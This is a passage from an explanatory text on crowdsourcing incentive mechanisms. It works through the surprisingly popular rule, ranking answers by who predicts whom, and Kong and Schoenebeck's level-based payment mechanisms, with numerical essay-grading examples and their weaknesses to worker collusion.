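A majority can do worse than its members, as it did in the art study. The average professional had a 30 per cent chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10 per cent of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and lowered her estimate accordingly, so a vote counted the same knowledge many times. The surprisingly popular rule in effect accepted the higher price once about a quarter of the panel voted for it.

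The improvement depended heavily on the questions. Errors fell by 48 per cent on state capitals but only 14 per cent on trivia. Every capitals question named the state's largest city, which misleads people when the capital is a smaller one. The researchers had also used pilot tests to choose trivia questions so that the majority was wrong on about half of them. Most requesters ask fewer misleading questions, so they have less to gain.

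*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that the rule assumes honest reports. Someone who wants an answer to win can predict a very low share for it, which makes its actual share look surprisingly high. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by using the truth serum to set workers' pay, but did not do so in these studies. Most participants received a flat fee, a donation to charity or feedback, and some competed for accuracy bonuses. The results therefore concern how to combine answers and do not show whether payment changes them. Other experimenters have tested the effect of payment.

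A requester can also use the chosen answer to score workers. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) proposes paying some workers for predicting the crowd's average beliefs, working out the truth from those predictions, and scoring everyone else's forecasts against it.

### When the surprising answer is wrong

If the evidence available to workers is misleading, the rule selects the answer that best fits that misleading evidence. The rule also depends on fairly exact predictions. Suppose workers are asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, and 90 per cent correctly say yes, but on average they predict that 93 per cent will. "No" is then surprisingly popular, because 10 per cent chose it and only 7 per cent were predicted to, so the rule overturns a large and correct majority. The theorem rules this out by assuming that workers reason perfectly from shared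 beliefs, but real workers do not.

Workers who find the prediction question too hard may answer 50 per cent. This pulls the result towards the majority's answer, which limits the harm but removes the benefit of asking for predictions. Such answers may explain the weak result on trivia, where the average prediction fell between 40 and 60 per cent on 81 per cent of the questions, compared with 22 per cent in the other studies.

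When a question has more than two possible answers, several can be more popular than predicted. Prelec and colleagues therefore use a longer calculation to identify which group of voters gives the truth the highest probability, and choose that group's answer. This can fail when the best-informed group votes for a wrong answer. In their counterexample, the members of one group give the correct answer a probability of 45 per cent, more than any other group does, but they vote for a wrong answer, to which they give 55 per cent.

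Predicting a full distribution also takes more work as the number of possible answers grows. Five items can be ranked in 120 ways, and a direct extension of the rule would require each worker to predict the share of workers choosing each one. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) avoids this by collecting partial votes and predictions and combining them with a new method.

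### Ranking answers by who can predict whom

Kong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior*, simplified the prediction question. They asked workers an open question and then asked what other people would answer. A worker might write "4" and predict "3". The requester doesn't have to know the plausible answers beforehand, and workers don't have to estimate percentages.

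The requester collects the replies in an answer-guess matrix, a table that shows, for each pair of different answers, how many workers gave the first and predicted the second. *Identifying Fast/Slow Thinking without Prior* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, gives the counts for the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host opens another door to reveal a goat, then lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Switching wins with probability 2/3, though many people say 1/2.

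| Answer | Workers who gave it | Predicted 2/3 | Predicted 1/2 | Predicted 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 34 | – | 26 | 14 |
| 1/2 | 35 | 1 | – | 17 |
| 1/3 | 6 | 1 | 4 | – |

Most workers who gave the right answer, 2/3, predicted the usual mistake, 1/2, but only one of the 35 who made that mistake predicted the right answer. To turn this into a ranking, the requester scores every possible order of the answers and picks the one with the highest score. For each pair of answers in an order, she counts the workers who gave the higher-ranked answer and predicted the lower-ranked one. She then squares these counts and adds them up. The order 2/3, 1/2, 1/3 scores 26² + 14² + 17² = 1,161. Putting 1/2 first and 2/3 second gives 1² + 17² + 14² = 486.

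The method assumes that people have different levels of sophistication, and that those at a lower level can never produce a higher level's answer, even when guessing what others will say. In a table that fitted this model perfectly, every prediction would be of an answer ranked below the worker's own. Maximising the sum of squares finds the ranking that comes closest to this. Predictions of higher-ranked answers show how badly the model fits. Kong and colleagues found that the fit was better on questions where the top-ranked answer was correct, so a requester without an answer key could treat a poor fit as a warning that the top-ranked answer may be wrong.

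They compared the top-ranked answer with the most common one on 152 questions:

| Questions | Number | Top-ranked answer correct | Most common answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 35 | 29 | 24 |
| The board game Go | 30 | 28 | 23 |
| General knowledge | 44 | 41 | 35 |
| Pronouncing Chinese characters | 43 | 36 | 34 |

Overall, the ranking halved the number of errors, from 36 to 18. In one problem, workers had to say how many times a circle revolves as it rolls once around another with three times its radius. The ranking put the correct answer, 4, first, although 16 people gave it and 134 said 3. It also put the correct answer first in the well-known problem in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without Prior* (Kong, 2021), the first version of the work, reported the order as 5 cents (the correct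 answer), 50 cents, and 10 cents (the usual mistake).

Kong and colleagues compared their method only with a plurality vote, so their results do not show whether it beats the surprisingly popular rule. The results partly support the idea that experts can foresee other people's mistakes. One question asked how likely a taxi is to be blue if 15 per cent of the city's taxis are blue and a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time says it is blue. Of the 16 people who gave the correct answer, 41 per cent, only five predicted the common mistake of 80 per cent. None predicted the answers of 12 or 20 per cent, which people who said 80 per cent did predict. The model therefore allows experts to miss some of the lower levels. Kong and Schoenebeck's 2018 paper, which proposes paying workers by level and includes a single-task mechanism based on predictions, assumes that experts can foresee all the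 lower levels.

The ranking method does not include payments for effort or honesty. Workers in these studies received a flat fee, except for the Go players, whose pay depended on how many problems they solved correctly. Kong and colleagues leave incentives to future work, and adding them would not be simple. When they asked which river forms the border between China and North Korea, 74 of 82 people named the Yalu. Only three gave the full answer, the Yalu and the Tumen, and the method ranked it first because all three predicted "Yalu" and none of the 74 predicted the full answer. If four more workers had agreed to name a river nobody else would think of and to predict "Yalu", their answer would have ranked first. A bonus for the top-ranked answer would have given them a reason to try this.

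## Paying for expertise by level

The ranking method of Kong and colleagues can show a requester which answer the better-informed workers gave, but it doesn't pay workers for becoming better informed. Kong and Schoenebeck had already proposed a payment rule in 2018, based on the same idea that experts can predict what novices will say. Under this rule, a worker reports what she saw at every level she reached, and the requester pays for each level according to what it adds to the levels below.

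The Maine expert no longer has to choose between the true answer and the popular one. She can enter "Florida" as the quick guess and "Maine" as the considered answer. If the requester puts little weight on quick guesses, most of her pay depends on whether "Maine" agrees with what other experts found.

### Levels, effort and foresight

Kong and Schoenebeck call each way of examining a task a method. One method has a higher level than another if using it requires a worker to use the other too. Reaching a higher level takes at least as much effort as reaching one below it.

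The levels of expertise are partially ordered, so some may have no rank relative to each other. For example, checking an essay's facts and checking its logic both require reading it, but a student can do either without the other.

Workers in this model differ only in how hard it is for them to reach a given level. Two workers at the same level draw signals from the same distribution, though noise may make their signals differ. An expert is therefore someone who reaches a high level easily, and a novice who put in enough effort would get equally accurate signals.

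The model assumes that workers with more effort or expertise know the beliefs of workers with less. It requires less of workers than the Bayesian truth serum does, because they don't have to predict the answers of people who know more than they do, and the lower-level reports are optional.

### Bias instead of noise

*Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016), by Yang Liu and Yiling Chen, presents one of the earlier models in which low effort only adds noise. Each worker chooses high or low effort, which affects only how likely her label is to be correct. If low-effort workers are right 60 per cent of the time and err independently, the requester can hire more of them, because the majority of 101 is right about 98 per cent of the time.

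Hiring more students who judge only the writing doesn't help in the same way, because they tend to misjudge the same essays. Similarly, many people wrongly answer Florida to the Africa question and hardly anyone answers Kansas, so Kong and Schoenebeck treat Florida's appeal as a separate signal that takes little effort to get. A careful worker can learn and report that signal, and the requester can then take it into account.

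### What a report adds

Kong and Schoenebeck's 2016 framework paid a worker for all the information her reports shared with a peer's. The 2018 rule uses conditional mutual information, which measures how much two workers' reports have in common beyond what a third, known signal already explains:

MI(X; Y | Z) = Σ Pr[z] × MI(X; Y | Z = z),

where the sum runs over the possible values z of the third signal. In effect, the requester sorts the essays into piles by Z, measures the mutual information within each pile, and averages the results, giving larger piles more weight. If two students both report an essay's length and she sorts by length, every essay in a pile gets the same report. Their agreement then counts for nothing.

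Suppose Nora and Paul grade essays with the accuracies of the running example. Take the pile of essays whose writing struck Paul favourably. Nora's signals change the chance that he also had a favourable signal about quality:

| What Nora saw | Chance that Paul's quality signal is favourable |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.6% |
| Favourable writing | 61.7% |
| Unfavourable writing | 50.0% |
| Favourable writing, favourable quality | 66.0% |
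| Favourable writing, unfavourable quality | 54.8% |
| Unfavourable writing, favourable quality | 58.0% |
| Unfavourable writing, unfavourable quality | 42.0% |

Nora's impression of the writing still helps a little, because Paul's is noisy and a second one gives a better idea of how well written the essay is. Her quality signal helps more. Averaged over both piles, her writing signal alone provides 0.0041 of information by Shannon's measure, and her two signals together provide 0.0115.

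The payment adds up such terms over all the levels:

payment = Σ αₘ × MI(her reports; a peer's report at level m | peers' reports at the levels below m).

The requester chooses the weight αₘ for each level. The table below gives the information terms that Kong and Schoenebeck calculated for the essays, before weighting. Each row shows the highest level a student reached, and she reports everything she saw on the way.

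| Highest level reached | Length | Writing, given length | Quality, given length and writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.6931 | 0 | 0 | 0.6931 |
| Writing | 0.6931 | 0.2218 | 0.0041 | 0.9190 |
| Quality | 0.6931 | 0.2259 | 0.0115 | 0.9305 |

Length makes up three-quarters of the total, although it is unrelated to quality in this example. A student who stops at the writing earns 0.9190 of the 0.9305, or about 99 per cent. In the quality column, however, a student who also judges quality earns 2.8 times as much as one who stops at the writing.

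Paying for the total at a single rate would be expensive. Judging quality takes a low-cost student 3 more units of effort than judging the writing but raises the total by only 0.0115, so the rate would have to be about 261 to make up for the extra effort. All ten students would then earn around 240 each, mostly for agreeing on length. The requester would spend about 2,400 unless she charged students a fee to take part. Eight of the students would still stop at judging the writing.

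Kong and Schoenebeck suggest that the same approach could make crowdsourced judgements fairer. If the requester treated stereotypes about race or sex as low-effort signals and gave them almost no weight, graders would earn almost nothing for agreement that came from those stereotypes.

### A weight of 424

To get quality reports from both low-cost students, the requester has to satisfy two conditions. Judging quality must pay at least the 5 units of effort it takes, and it must leave a student at least as well off as stopping sooner. Kong and Schoenebeck looked for the cheapest weights that do this and found about zero for length, 0.556 for writing and 424 for quality. A student who judges quality then expects

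424 × 0.0115 + 0.556 × 0.2259 ≈ 5.00,

and one who stops at the writing expects

424 × 0.0041 + 0.556 × 0.2218 ≈ 1.86.

Students who need less effort to judge the work break even by judging its quality. Judging only the writing would take them 2 units of effort and leave them with a loss of 0.14. Students who need more effort would lose 5 by judging quality and 2.14 by judging only the writing, so they do nothing. The requester pays 10 in total.

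She cannot pay less, because 10 is exactly the two students' own effort and neither will work at a loss. But other weights cost the same:

| Weight on writing | Weight on quality | Expected pay for judging quality | Expected pay for stopping at the writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 435 | 5.00 | 1.78 |
| 0.556 | 424 | 5.00 | 1.86 |
| 1.26 | 410 | 5.00 | 1.96 |

All three rows assume a tiny positive weight on length, which gives students a reason to report it. A sensible requester would also pay slightly more than the minimum, since students who exactly break even gain nothing by taking part. If she set the weights 1 per cent too low, both students would stop working.

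For ten units, the requester gets only two students' judgements. Even if she combines all their signals in the best way, she will identify the essay's true quality only about 80 per cent of the time. To get quality reports from all ten students, she would have to pay each at least 10, because the rule pays the same for the same information whatever a worker's costs. A weight of about 870 on quality would achieve this for a total of 100. The low-cost students would each make a profit of 5, and the majority of the ten quality signals would be right about 90 per cent of the time.

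### Prudent workers and potent weights

Kong and Schoenebeck say that a worker is prudent if she does two things:

- She chooses the level at which her expected payment, minus her effort, is greatest. For this comparison, she assumes that the requester has honest reports from other workers at every level.
- She honestly reports everything she has learned.

With the weights above, prudence leads a low-cost student to judge quality and a high-cost student to do nothing.

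A payment rule is potent if prudence is each worker's best choice when she expects everyone else to be prudent. The weights are potent if at least two workers would prudently choose each top level (a level with no other above it). Potent weights always exist, because the requester can set the top levels' weights high enough and keep the others close to zero. But to find them, the requester needs to know roughly how much effort each level takes and how workers' signals are related.

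The main theorem is that the rule is dominantly truthful with any nonnegative weights, and also potent if the weights are potent. Truthfulness follows from information monotonicity, as in the 2016 framework. Nora cannot increase any term of the payment by lying or leaving something out, whatever the others do. Since no weight is negative, she cannot increase the sum either.

The proof that the rule is potent then brings in effort:

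1. Potent weights lead at least two prudent workers to each top level. If Nora is one of them, at least one other remains.
2. That worker has also seen the signals at every level below, and reports them. The requester therefore has honest reports from someone other than Nora for every term in Nora's payment.
3. Nora's best payment at each level is then exactly the amount she assumed when making the prudent choice, so that choice is best for her.

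If only one student judged quality, the requester would have nobody to compare her with, and her extra work would earn nothing. For the same reason, all ten students doing no work is also an equilibrium.

### Other arrangements that pay more

The theorem does not show that prudence pays workers better than every other arrangement. Suppose all ten students enter the essay's length on the line for quality and leave the other lines blank. The requester then has no separate length report to condition on. Each student earns 424 × 0.6931, or about 294, for one unit of effort. No student can gain by changing her report, so this is an equilibrium too.

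It is fragile, though, because a single student could reduce everyone else's payment to almost nothing, and lose none of her own, by entering the length on its proper line. The requester could also measure the length herself and condition on it regardless of what the students reported.

Neither remedy works for a cue that outsiders do not know about. Kong and Schoenebeck acknowledge that their premise may fail if less sophisticated workers collude on something that looks irrelevant, such as the third letter of an essay's third word. Students who based their quality grades on that letter could earn up to 294 each, even if somebody reported the length and writing honestly. A careful grader would not know about the arrangement, so she could not report the cue, and her judgement would agree with theirs only by chance.

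### Why nobody can run the rule as it stands

Like the 2016 framework, the rule requires probabilities that the requester never sees. With one essay, she sees just one combination of reports. Kong and Schoenebeck therefore call their rule a paradigm and admit to "wishful thinking" in assuming that workers submit whole distributions.

However, she does not need the exact mutual information. If workers care only about their average payment, an estimate that is correct on average gives them the same incentives. The versions that can be run in practice get such estimates by using several tasks or asking workers for predictions. Large weights magnify errors in these estimates. With a weight of 424, an error of 0.01 in the information measure changes a payment by more than 4, when the whole payment should be 5.

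### Whether experts know what novices think

Psychologists have found that people who know something often misjudge those who do not, a bias called the curse of knowledge. In *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, Tullis and Feder (2022) had 131 students answer 40 trivia questions three times. After each attempt, the students saw the correct answer and estimated how many others would know it without studying.

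| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 43% | 81% | 88% |
| Overestimate of others' knowledge, in percentage points | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Correlation between estimates and actual difficulty | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The falling correlation matters more for this payment rule than the growing overestimate. If an expert always guessed 12 points too high, anyone who knew this could subtract the 12 points without losing information. But her reports contain less information if she becomes worse at telling easy questions from hard ones. The correlation fell only slightly, and in a second experiment students judged difficulty better when they had seen the answers. Some knowledge therefore seems to help people understand novices, although repeated exposure may reduce the benefit.

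People may not notice when knowledge harms their predictions. In *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006) found that most participants in one experiment hired informed people to predict how uninformed people would perform, and earned less as a result. In another experiment, a significant number paid for the information themselves. Tullis and Feder also cite research on accounting decisions in which rewards and penalties did not reduce this bias, so paying experts to predict how novices will perform may not make their predictions accurate.

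Other studies give the premise more support. Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences*, asked 432 Mechanical Turk workers to compare countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by price, and to predict other people's answers. In the two-group model they fitted, experts' own answers were close to the truth, but their predictions of other people's answers were far from it. Non-experts' answers and predictions were both far from the truth. *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models* (2024) added an intermediate group, whose answers fell between those of the other two groups and whose predictions were about as widely spread as the experts'.

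This suggests that experts expect others to make mistakes, which is easier than predicting which ones. The three-group analysis also assumed from the start that experts' answers would be closest to the truth, so that part of the pattern is not independent evidence.

Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, tested whether people who expect to disagree with the crowd know more. They asked 459 people to judge whether school science statements were true and to predict the average answer. They gave more weight to people whose own estimate was further from the average they predicted. After they made both sets of combined forecasts more extreme by the same formula, the weighted forecasts scored about 6 points better than the simple average on a 100-point scale. This suggests that people's sense of differing from the crowd contains some information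 about expertise, but it does not show that they could predict a novice's answer to a particular question.

Payment by level works much less well if experts cannot foresee what novices will say. Suppose Nora can judge an essay's quality but cannot predict how its writing would strike a hasty reader. With the weights above, she expects about 3.5 for work that costs her 5. The result is worse if nobody reports the writing, because the requester then cannot condition on it. In that case, a student who reads only for the writing expects 7.8 by reporting her impression, while Nora expects 5.4 for her quality signal alone. Honesty remains each student's best reporting strategy, but the payments now favour the work that takes less effort.

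The requester can protect herself by getting the lower-level reports from other graders. Kong and Schoenebeck suggest giving some graders only 15 seconds per piece of work and valuing the careful graders' reports for what they add to the hasty ones. In the essay example, if the careful graders could not report the writing at all, the weight on quality would have to rise to about 750. Two careful graders would then cost about 12 instead of 10, plus the hasty graders' pay. The careful graders would not have to predict anyone's reports.

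### Expertise without a ladder

Some experts reach an answer without first thinking as a novice would. Kong and colleagues allow for this in their later ranking model, in which a person may use the most sophisticated method without first running the simpler ones. A trained geographer might recall that the answer is Maine without first being tempted by Florida.

Some workers also don't know which level they have reached. In the forecasting study *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, 32 participants described themselves as extremely knowledgeable, but their combined predictions were worse than those of the whole sample. Under payment by level, an overconfident worker could also reduce a real expert's pay. If Paul's quality reports were pure noise, Nora's expected payment for judging quality would fall from 5 to about 0.13.

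The partial order helps when experts specialise, because a requester could treat fact-checking and logic-checking as separate top levels above ordinary reading, as long as at least two workers chose each. But the formula removes only what lower levels explain. The requester would therefore pay twice for anything else the two specialisms share, including a cue that nobody listed as a lower level.

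*Truthful Information Elicitation from Hybrid Crowds* (Han, Ruan and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes people by the form of answer they can give, without using a hierarchy of expertise levels. In its weather example, experts can give a probability of sunshine, while others can say only whether rain or sunshine is more likely. Experts have a finer signal, but not necessarily a more accurate one. Han and colleagues note that a bad doctor may be less accurate than a good mother. The requester doesn't know who belongs to which group or how large the groups are. The paper presents two payment rules under which it is an equilibrium for people to report honestly in the form that suits their knowledge.

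Their rules do not require experts to have seen what novices saw, but they assume that everyone knows how each group's signals are distributed, and that people's signals are independent of each other once the truth is fixed. Students who judge essays by how well they are written violate the second assumption, because a well-written essay with poor substance will usually mislead them all.

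## Three mechanisms that pay by level, and what they assume

Payment by level depends on probabilities that the requester never sees, so Kong and Schoenebeck designed three hierarchical mutual information mechanisms (HMIMs) that estimate the payment from what she can collect. Multi-HMIM needs only a few tasks per worker, but the requester must know the levels beforehand. Learning-based Multi-HMIM lets her work out the levels from the reports, but it needs a very large number of tasks. Single-HMIM works with one task, but workers have to forecast each other's signals.

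### A few tasks and known levels

Under Multi-HMIM, a student states for each essay which level she reached and what she saw there. She may also fill in the lines for other levels, including guesses about levels she did not reach. Suppose Nora's partner is Paul, who says he judged quality. To score her quality grades:

1. The requester picks one essay at random and keeps only those essays that have the same length and writing reports from other students.
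2. For each kept essay that Nora and Paul both graded, she adds 1 if their quality grades match.
3. Each time, she also draws one of Nora's grades and Paul's grade for a different kept essay, and subtracts 1 if those two match.
4. She multiplies the total by twice the weight on quality.

She scores the writing reports in the same way among essays of the same length, and scores the length reports across all the essays. The bonus and penalty come from Dasgupta and Ghosh, and the sorting in step 1 is new.

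Take five essays of equal length. To keep the example simple, suppose Nora and Paul always agree with each other, whichever way they grade.

| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 | Essay 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing report | Good | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Quality grade if both copy the writing | Good | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Quality grade if both judge quality | Good | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |

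If the requester draws essay 2, she keeps essays 1, 2 and 4. Students who copied the writing have called all three good, so they get three bonuses and three penalties and score zero. Students who judged quality also get three bonuses, but their grades for two different essays match only a third of the time, so they score 2 on average. If she draws essay 3, she keeps essays 3 and 5, and the average scores are again zero and 2. Without the sorting, both pairs of students would average 3.

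If the sorting leaves only one essay, there is too little to compare, and the score is zero whatever the students wrote. If nobody has reported the lower levels, the requester skips the sorting and compares grades across all the essays.

### What quality earns once writing is accounted for

Real graders disagree, so the actual scores are much smaller. Kong and Schoenebeck do not calculate them for their essay example, but they can be calculated from its probabilities. If both students judge quality, both will have a favourable signal on 38.6 per cent of the essays whose writing struck Paul favourably, compared with 0.596² = 35.5 per cent by chance, a difference of 0.031. Shared unfavourable signals exceed chance by the same amount, so Nora's score is 0.062. Her score is the same on the essays whose writing struck Paul unfavourably.

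If Nora judges only the writing and enters that judgement as her quality grade, her report and Paul's quality signal are both favourable on 50.6 per cent of the first group, compared with 48.9 per cent expected by chance. Doubling the difference gives 0.035.

| What Nora enters as quality | Score without sorting | Score with sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Her quality signal | 0.080 | 0.062 |
| Her writing signal | 0.096 | 0.035 |

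With sorting, a student therefore earns more by reporting the quality signal than by any other use of the two signals. Otherwise, she would do better to report the writing, even if she had already judged the quality.

Reporting how well written an essay is still earns something because Paul's impression of the writing is noisy. If the requester could sort the essays by how well written they really were, the writing signal would score zero and the quality signal 0.051. Using several students' impressions instead of one would bring her closer to that sorting.

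### What the few-task version assumes

Multi-HMIM needs few tasks because the requester assumes that workers' honest signals are positively correlated at every level, even among tasks with the same lower-level reports. She then knows in advance that matches will be more common than chance and mismatches less common, so she doesn't have to estimate the direction of each difference. Aznag and colleagues proved that, without such assumptions, no payment based on three tasks can discourage every kind of distortion.

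The guarantee is correspondingly weaker than dominant truthfulness. Honesty is Nora's best reporting strategy if the others report honestly or leave lines blank. If Paul reversed his quality grades, her honest grades would earn −0.062 on average.

Kong and Schoenebeck also assume that a worker's signal at a given level contains everything she knows about other workers' signals at that level. This lets the requester compare quality only with quality, instead of comparing everything Nora saw with each of Paul's reports. In the fuller comparison, Nora's three signals can occur in eight combinations, while each of Paul's has two possible values. Kong later showed that a dominantly truthful payment from a fixed number of tasks must average zero for the worker with more possible answers. That result rules out the fuller comparison at least for length, where there are no lower levels to sort by.

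The essay example violates this assumption. Among essays whose writing Paul liked, when Nora's quality signal is favourable, his is too 66 per cent of the time if she also liked the writing and 58 per cent if she did not. Her impression of the writing therefore gives her extra information about his quality signal. Here that information is too weak to change her best report, but a requester could not count on that with other essays.

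A student might also judge half the essays carefully, skim the rest and claim to have judged them all. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that this never beats the better of judging them all and skimming them all. In the essay example, she would score about halfway between 0.035 and 0.062 for about half the extra effort. This step of the proof also requires workers' best guesses about a level they skipped to be positively correlated with the real signals.

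Like other multi-task schemes, Multi-HMIM requires tasks that look alike to a worker before she examines them. This requirement excludes fewer tasks than it does in the other schemes, because the requester can treat a tempting wrong answer as a lower level. In a geography quiz, the requester could compare considered answers only among questions that drew the same quick guess. A worker would then earn little by answering "Florida" just because it is the obvious reply. The workers and the requester must know the list of levels, which Kong and Schoenebeck name as a limitation.

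### Many tasks and unknown levels

If the requester does not know the levels, she can try to discover them by seeing whose answers go together. In Learning-based Multi-HMIM, each worker examines all her tasks in the same way and submits her answers as one list. She can add further lists showing what she saw at lower levels, and call them whatever she likes. The requester then proceeds as follows:

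1. She measures the mutual information between every two lists and groups those that share more than a set amount.
2. She ranks one group above another if a worker whose main list is in the first also supplied a list in the second.
3. She sets a weight for each group and pays by the rule for payment by level, using probabilities estimated from the lists.

She leaves Nora's lists out when she forms the groups for Nora's own payment, so Nora cannot influence which groups she is compared with.

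If the tasks are similar and numerous enough to reveal the true probabilities, this mechanism is dominantly truthful, even if the requester groups the lists wrongly. Nora would then be paid for the information her reports share with the wrong lists, but she still could not increase that information by distorting her reports. The requester needs the right groups to reward effort as intended, so Kong and Schoenebeck assume that two lists from the same level always share more information than some threshold, and two lists from different levels always share less.

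The paper's own essay example has no such gap. The Shannon mutual information between two students' writing grades is 0.222. Between one student's writing grades and another's quality grades it is 0.0185, according to the paper's appendix. On the same probabilities, it is only 0.0129 between two students' quality grades. A threshold low enough to group the quality grades together would therefore also include the writing grades, while one high enough to exclude the writing grades would put each student's quality grades in a separate group. Honest reporting would still pay best, but the theorem would no longer guarantee that the requester finds the levels or rewards students for reaching the top one.

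Kong and Schoenebeck acknowledge that their analysis needs an infinite number of tasks, and leave the number needed in practice to future work. That number is likely to be large when signals are this noisy. If two students grade 20 essays at random, coincidences make their lists appear to share about 0.025 on average, nearly twice what two careful quality graders actually share.

### One task and a forecast

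With a single essay, or a single question about Africa, the requester has nothing to sort. Single-HMIM instead asks a worker to report her signals at every level she reached and to forecast what another worker saw at the highest of them. She can add forecasts for other levels. Her payment has two parts:

- For each forecast, a strictly proper scoring rule pays her according to what another worker at that level reported.
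- The requester finds another worker who reported exactly the same signals and deducts an amount that grows with the difference between their forecasts. If there is no such worker, she deducts nothing.

The deduction resembles Radanovic and Faltings's penalty, except that the requester applies it to a worker's whole set of signals.

Suppose Nora liked an essay's writing but not its substance. Her honest forecast should then be a 52 per cent chance that another student's quality signal is favourable. If she had liked both, it would be 65 per cent. If she falsely reports that she liked both but keeps her honest forecast, the logarithmic rule deducts 0.033 when she is compared with an honest student who liked both. She can avoid this deduction by changing her forecast to 65 per cent, but she loses an average of 0.034 from her forecasting score. She loses nothing by reporting honestly, because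 another honest student with the same signals will make the same forecast.

This argument assumes that all workers started with the same beliefs and that any two workers with different signals make different forecasts. Under those assumptions, honesty is strictly best for a worker when the others are honest. The two multi-task mechanisms allow workers to start with different beliefs.

Real workers who tick the same boxes could honestly make different forecasts, and both would lose money for it. One may round to the nearest ten, and another may have a finer impression than the form can record, like the students in the model by Frongillo and colleagues. A lie can also go unpenalised if few students reach the top level. If only Nora and Paul judged quality, there would be a 43 per cent chance that Paul honestly reported liking both. Otherwise, Nora could lie without a deduction.

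The choice of scoring rule also matters. Logarithmic scores are never positive, so a worker would do better to leave every optional forecast blank. Adding a constant solves this. If the constant is ln 2, a student who knows nothing and forecasts 50 per cent scores zero. A student who has judged only the writing averages 0.0185 for her quality forecast, and one who has also judged the quality averages 0.0267. The first student therefore gets 69 per cent of the full amount, compared with 36 per cent under the original rule, because Single-HMIM does not subtract what the writing already explains.

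Kong and Schoenebeck suggest making the forecast optional by asking a worker only for the most common answer, and only if she believes it differs from her own. This is close to the question Kong and colleagues later used to rank answers by who could predict whose answers.

### A secret code on the quality line

Suppose the whole class skips the reading and looks only at each essay's length. Under Multi-HMIM, students earn almost nothing for entering the length on the length line, because that line has almost no weight. If they also copy it onto the quality line, their score there is zero, because the requester compares quality grades only among essays of equal length, and each student has given all of those the same grade.

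Suppose the students use the code that Kong and Schoenebeck warn about, and call an essay "good" if the third letter of its third word comes from a set that covers about half the essays. Sorting by length and writing does not help, because the letter is unrelated to both. In every pile, the students' quality grades match always on the same essay and half the time on different ones. They score 0.5, about eight times what honest quality grades earn.

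The same code works against the other two mechanisms. The table gives the average score on the quality line before weighting. The measures differ, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Mechanism | Everyone judges quality | One student judges only the writing | Everyone uses the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-HMIM | 0.062 | 0.035 | 0.50 |
| Learning-based Multi-HMIM, with the right groups | 0.0115 | 0.0041 | 0.693 |
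| Single-HMIM, logarithmic rule plus ln 2 | 0.0267 | 0.0185 | 0.693 |

Learning-based Multi-HMIM is especially vulnerable because lists based on the letter agree perfectly, which makes them far easier to group than honest quality grades. If the students also supply honest grades for writing as a lower level, the requester will conclude that the letter reflects more expertise.

A lone honest student earns nothing on the quality line in any of these cases, so using the letter is an equilibrium. Under Multi-HMIM, a student earns more on this line by using the letter than by grading honestly once about 11 per cent of her possible partners use it, even before counting the effort she saves.

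This is consistent with the theorems, because a potent mechanism makes prudence an equilibrium but not necessarily the best-paid one. The mechanisms therefore suit strangers on a large platform better than classmates, because strangers would have to find each other before they could agree on a letter.

Kong and Schoenebeck ran no experiments, which might have shown how often workers try anything of the kind. They call for real-world tests, which they note would need a suitable user interface. Kong and colleagues later wrote that the framework had not been validated empirically and was hard to test, because workers must either do several tasks or report whole distributions.

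### Correcting the scores instead of the incentives

A requester who trusts workers to be honest but not thorough can use their forecasts to correct the result. Lu and Kong (2023), in *Calibrating "Cheap Signals" in Peer Review without a Prior*, do this for conferences, where different reviewers handle different papers. In one of their examples, reviewers are unconsciously inclined to accept a paper with a long proof. In their model, each reviewer of a paper reacts to its merits with some probability, and otherwise votes according to a bias that all the paper's reviewers share.

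Each reviewer votes and predicts how another reviewer of the same paper will vote. For accept-or-reject votes, the corrected score is

(share voting to accept − share expected beforehand) / √(q₁q₀(a − r)),

where a and r are the average chances of another "accept" vote as predicted by reviewers who voted to accept and to reject. The expected share q₁ is r/(r + 1 − a), and q₀ is 1 − q₁. The subtraction removes the bias, because reviewers who know about it include it in their predictions. The division corrects for careless reviewing, which pulls all papers' results closer together.

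Suppose there are three equally common kinds of paper, which careful reviewers would accept 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the time. Paper A is the best kind and gets careful reviews, so 70 per cent of its reviewers vote to accept it. Paper B is the middle kind, but half its reviewers vote to accept it because it has a long proof. The other half split evenly, so Paper B gets 75 per cent and would win on votes. But its reviewers expected a paper with such a proof to get 75 per cent, so its corrected score is zero. Paper A's reviewers expected 50 per cent, so its corrected score is about 1.2.

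Lu and Kong prove that, with the correction, the chance of ranking two papers wrongly approaches zero as the number of reviewers grows. In their simulations with small panels, the correction also made fewer errors than the average vote. Unlike payment by level, it does not require anyone to list the signals that take little effort to get. However, reviewers must know how their colleagues are biased, and at least some must react to the paper's merits. The correction also gives reviewers who skim no reason to read more carefully.

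### A different question for each kind of worker

In Han and colleagues' weather example, each worker can either state a probability of sunshine or choose "likely sunny" or "likely rainy". The difficulty is setting payments so that no worker gains by choosing a form of answer that doesn't fit her knowledge.

Their composite elicitation mechanism compares workers who chose the same form. Two workers who state probabilities p and q each receive

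ln(pq/P + (1 − p)(1 − q)/(1 − P)),

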